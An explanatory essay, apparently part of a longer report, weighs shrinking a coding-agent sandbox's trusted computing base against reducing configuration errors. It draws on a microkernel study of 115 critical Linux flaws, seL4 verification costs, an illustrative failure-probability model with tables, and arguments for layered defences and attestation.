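Configuration also matters because the operator's choice of syscall filter partly determines how much kernel code a hostile program can reach. Defenders of small bases can reply that no setting can expose code that isn't on the machine, while an operator can disable a filter by mistake, for example by starting a Docker container in privileged mode.

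### Critical Linux flaws on an imaginary microkernel

Engineers had long accepted the benefits of a small trusted computing base, but Biggs and colleagues knew of no study that had measured them. They examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public register listed as critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) in late 2017. They then considered how each flaw would have affected an imaginary operating system that had all of Linux's features but was built on a microkernel such as seL4, with each service running in its own process with only the privileges it needs.

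The researchers judged each flaw by its effect on an imaginary application that has no bugs of its own and needs a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of them independently classified each flaw, assuming the worst it could do, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to classify three flaws, which left 112.

| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
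|---|---|---|
| None, thanks to the microkernel's structure | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Possible theft or alteration of data, but no control of the whole system | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would thus have eliminated 40% of the flaws, and 96% would no longer have been critical. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Separating the system into processes would have eliminated nearly three times as many flaws as verification would have eliminated on top of that. A driver that runs outside the kernel cannot give an attacker the kernel's powers, even if the kernel is unverified.

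The more useful figure for a claim like "cannot read my SSH key" is 57%, the share of flaws that could not have led to the theft or alteration of the application's data. Many of the remaining flaws were in parts that the application still needs, such as the file system. A compromised file system can read any file that the application has not encrypted.

The study supports the idea that hostile code does less harm when an application has to trust fewer components. It is weaker evidence about how secure a real replacement would be, because the hypothetical system would need its own drivers and file systems, with new flaws that nobody could count. The application also protects itself against faulty services, for example by encrypting its network traffic, which the researchers admit most existing programs would not do. Heiser, one of the researchers, also helped create seL4.

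The sample limits what the study can show about agents. Severity scores favour flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, but a hostile package is already running on the developer's machine. A register of software flaws also leaves out configuration errors such as a home directory mounted by mistake, so the study cannot establish whether a small trusted base matters more than configuration.

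### Why only small programs get complete proofs

*Reducing the Trusted Computing Base* (Lie, 2005) lists practical reasons to prefer small code: people can audit it more easily, harden it with less effort, and rewrite it in a safer language. According to Lie, the effort that many analysis tools need grows exponentially with program size.

Heiser's *seL4* (2026) states that the effort of a formal proof grows with the square of the specification's size. The first seL4 correctness proof took 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of C. If specification size grew in proportion to code size, the same rule would give about 100 million person-years for Linux's 26 million lines. Heiser's blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) calls verifying Linux "completely out of the question". Dividing a system into ten independent modules could ideally cut the work to a tenth, but Linux's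 parts all run together in one kernel.

These estimates come from proofs that people wrote largely by hand. Language models can now write some proofs, so the practical limit may become how much specification people can review. A larger trusted base usually needs a longer specification.

Critics also point out that seL4's proofs leave out hardware faults and timing leaks, and Heiser acknowledges that the proofs so far apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. These gaps limit what can be claimed for seL4, but they aren't a reason to prefer Linux, which relies on the same processors, can also leak through timing, and has no proof for the rest of its code.

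### Cheaper attacks and faster fixes

In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting flaws and that attackers currently have the advantage. But defenders can use the same models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects on cyber conflict and reaches no single conclusion about which side will gain.

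The outcome depends partly on whether defenders can install the fixes. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a future in which AI agents continually scan software and patch the flaws they find, and predicts that attackers would then concentrate on old software that defenders cannot patch reliably. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that some well-equipped companies may be able to verify all their software, but argue that most rely heavily on old software and have too few security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* similarly concludes that AI helps only those defenders who can deal with the findings and ship the fixes, and that for others it mostly reveals problems sooner.

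Suppose AI makes attackers ten times as likely to exploit any given flaw, and defenders use AI to remove nine out of ten flaws before attackers can use them. The two effects cancel out, but only for operators who install the updates. An operator who never installs them faces the full tenfold increase. Dai Zovi's multiplier is therefore as much a reason to keep installed versions current, which is a matter of configuration, as it is to reduce reachable code.

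### An illustrative model

A simple formula makes it possible to compare the two risks:

failure chance = 1 − (1 − *c*) × exp(−λ*N*)

Here *c* is the chance of a configuration error that lets hostile code break the security claim. *N* is the number of reachable lines of code, in thousands, and λ is the expected number of flaws per thousand lines that an attacker finds and can use. The security claim holds only if there is no such error and no such flaw. If flaws are scattered at random through the code, the chance of having none is exp(−λ*N*).

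These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an agent sandbox. Let *c* be 30%, *N* be 90 and λ be 0.01, or one usable flaw per 100,000 lines. The expected number of usable flaws is 0.9, so the chance of having none is about 41%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a correct configuration gives about a 28% chance that the sandbox holds and a 72% chance that it fails.

Cutting the reachable code from 90,000 lines to 10,000 lowers the failure chance to 37%. Cutting the chance of a configuration error from 30% to 1% lowers it only to 60%. Doing both lowers it to 10%. With these numbers, shrinking the base helps more than reducing configuration errors, but if only the base shrinks, most of the remaining risk comes from configuration.

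A cut from 90 to 10 is large. If the line counts from the 2020 coverage tests were the right values for *N*, replacing a container (about 91) with Firecracker (about 77) would lower the chance of failure only from about 72% to 68%. However, those counts probably understate Firecracker's advantage.

### Where configuration matters more

Changing a single input can reverse the result. Each row of the table still compares cutting the trusted base to 10,000 lines with cutting the chance of a configuration error to 1%.

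| Starting inputs | No change | Less code | Better configuration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72% | 37% | 60% | 10% |
| 30,000 reachable lines | 48% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| 60% chance of a configuration error | 84% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| A tenth as many usable flaws per line | 36% | 31% | 10% | 2% |
| Ten times as many usable flaws per line | Over 99.9% | 74% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

With the other inputs unchanged, improving configuration becomes the better choice if the starting code has fewer than about 45,000 lines, if λ is below about 0.0043, or if the chance of a configuration error is above about 56%.

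An error rate that high is plausible. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes a large company where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password. He argues that setup is simpler than code, but that less skilled people usually do it and must repeat it for every installation, so "we should expect that it's usually wrong". In Prasakis's informal survey, between 51% and 62% of the people who used coding agents ran them without isolation, depending on how you count those who relied on a built-in sandbox. So for many developers, the size of a sandbox's trusted base is probably not yet the main problem.

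The bottom row of the table represents the lower end of Dai Zovi's range. Once usable flaws are ten times as common, better configuration alone makes almost no difference, because an attacker will nearly always find a way through 90,000 lines. At the upper end, with a hundred times as many flaws, even 10,000 lines are almost certain to contain a usable one. Keeping the risk from code below 10% would then require a base of about 100 lines, or code with far fewer flaws per line. This is a good argument for verification rather than just less code, because verification can make λ very small for the properties it covers.

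### Are the two failures independent?

The formula assumes that configuration errors and usable flaws in the code occur independently. In practice, the same careless operator may mount the home directory and forget to update the kernel. The two failures would then tend to occur in the same installations, so the total chance of failure would be lower than the formula gives.

In the starting case, the chance of a configuration error is 30% and the chance of a usable flaw is 59%. The total chance of having at least one of these problems is 59% if every misconfigured sandbox also has a usable flaw, and 89% if no sandbox has both. Cutting the code brings the total to between 30% and 40%, while improving the configuration brings it to between 59% and 60%. The smaller base therefore remains the better choice in this case, however the two failures are related.

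A greater difficulty is that configuration can change the formula's other inputs. Switching off a syscall filter does not directly expose the SSH key, but if it makes 80,000 more lines reachable, the chance of a usable flaw rises from about 10% to 59%. The formula counts this as a problem with the base, though a setting caused it. An outdated kernel has a similar effect, because every published flaw the operator has not fixed raises λ.

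Smaller bases can also make configuration harder. Developers building on seL4, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes", must supply the missing services and decide which of them may communicate. If this work raised the chance of a configuration error from 30% to 60%, the cut to 10,000 lines would lower the failure chance from 72% to only 64%, instead of to 37%.

The model also assigns every line the same risk. Flaws tend to be less common in code that many people use every day, so removing one neglected driver may help more than removing a much larger, well-tested component.

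### Several layers instead of one small base

Some security engineers prefer several barriers to one small one. Christodorescu and colleagues call it a classic lesson of computer security that strengthening a single component is rarely enough. They recommend deterministic checks at many levels, including the hardware, operating system, application and network. Lampson gives an example of layering that combines a firewall, an operating-system sandbox and a check within the application. He notes that layering offers no guarantees but seems to help in practice.

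Layering challenges the idea that a claim is only as strong as the base beneath it. If an attacker has to defeat two separate barriers, a flaw in one does not make the claim false. In the model, two independent layers that each have a 72% chance of failure would both fail about 51% of the time. A single layer with 10,000 reachable lines of code would fail less often, at 37%. Two such layers would both fail 13% of the time, which is almost as good as one small layer with nearly perfect configuration.

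A second layer can also compensate for a wrong setting, which a smaller trusted base cannot do. If the developer mounts the home directory by mistake, a correct network rule may still stop the snippet from sending the SSH key to an attacker.

These calculations hold only if the layers fail independently and an attacker has to get through all of them. A syscall filter, Landlock and a namespace do not fail independently, because they share a kernel. Lampson points out that if an organisation runs several different systems with access to the same critical data, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. Adding a second agent sandbox that can also read the customer records would increase the risk in the same way.

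Lampson considers detecting and recovering from attacks more important than preventing them, as with burglary. Recovery works well against some of the dangers in the monthly report. A developer can restore deleted files from a backup and replace a stolen SSH key, but nothing can make the customer records secret again after a leak. Claims about secrecy therefore depend more on prevention than claims about damage do, which means they also depend more on the trusted computing base.

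### Necessary, sufficient or the best next investment?

People who recommend a small trusted computing base may mean that it is necessary for a strong security claim, sufficient for one, or the best thing to work on next, and the evidence differs for each.

A strong security claim, one that should hold against an attacker who can search for unknown flaws, needs evidence about every component whose failure would break it. So far, only small components have had evidence that complete. Bernstein has heard of half-million-line systems believed to be bug-free, and he finds it conceivable that every bug could be eliminated from much larger ones, but he expects isolating most of the code to take less effort and give more confidence. A small trusted base is therefore necessary in practice for strong claims, though AI-written proofs may relax that limit. Weaker claims don't need one, since even a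 kernel with thousands of bugs will reliably stop code with a mistaken path from deleting the home directory.

A small trusted base is not sufficient. In the model, even a sandbox with no reachable code fails 30% of the time, because its configuration may be wrong. Pirch and colleagues describe an agent called IronClaw that runs tools in WebAssembly and limits their access to files and web addresses. These limits apply only to tools that the agent calls directly, not to those it reaches through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents. Those tools do not run in the WebAssembly runtime, so the runtime cannot confine them, however small it is.

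Hurst, who also calls reduction necessary but not sufficient, adds that an attacker who replaces a small trusted program with a lookalike gains everything the original protected. He therefore recommends attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running, and public logs that nobody can secretly rewrite. He has an interest in this approach because he is building a certificate service on these principles, but the risk of substitution is real wherever someone else operates the machine.

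Whether shrinking the base is the best next step depends on what the operator already has and how much work each improvement takes. In the model's starting case, lowering the chance of a configuration error by one percentage point helps as much as removing about 1,400 reachable lines. A developer might achieve the first by spending an hour on policy tests, but few could remove 1,400 lines from a kernel. The case for starting with configuration is even stronger for someone who runs no sandbox.

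Attacks on agents so far also suggest that permissions deserve early attention. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks and found that the attackers had not needed sophisticated technical tools. In four cases the agent had more privileges than it should have, and nearly all involved information flowing where it should not. They picked the cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportions are not estimates of how often each weakness occurs.

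A developer can sometimes shrink the trusted base for one security claim with little effort. Hurst gives the example of programs that keep an SSH key in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in recent Macs. Even software with full control of macOS cannot copy the key, so the claim that nobody can steal it no longer depends on the macOS kernel. Such software may still be able to use the key while it controls the machine, so the claim that nobody can misuse it still depends on the kernel.

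The balance is different for companies that make sandboxes or rent them to strangers. As Lampson observes, programmers write code once, while every installation has its own setup, so when a maker improves the base or chooses a better default, all its users benefit. Lampson recommends giving users a few simple settings and having software translate them into the system's many switches, much as Wang and Zheng compile a written policy into kernel rules. A cloud provider that has already automated and tested its configuration will usually gain more from reducing reachable code, because its customers include people looking for flaws.

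A small trusted base need not be too slow. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates that moving a busy server's operating-system services out of the kernel would add about 4% to its processor use. The main obstacle is the software that has to be rebuilt. LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. LionsOS keeps its components small partly by fixing policies in advance for one purpose, such as controlling a vehicle or a payment terminal. A coding agent needs compilers, package managers and permissions that change from one command to the next, so its makers cannot simplify the system as far without giving up some tasks that developers want it to do.
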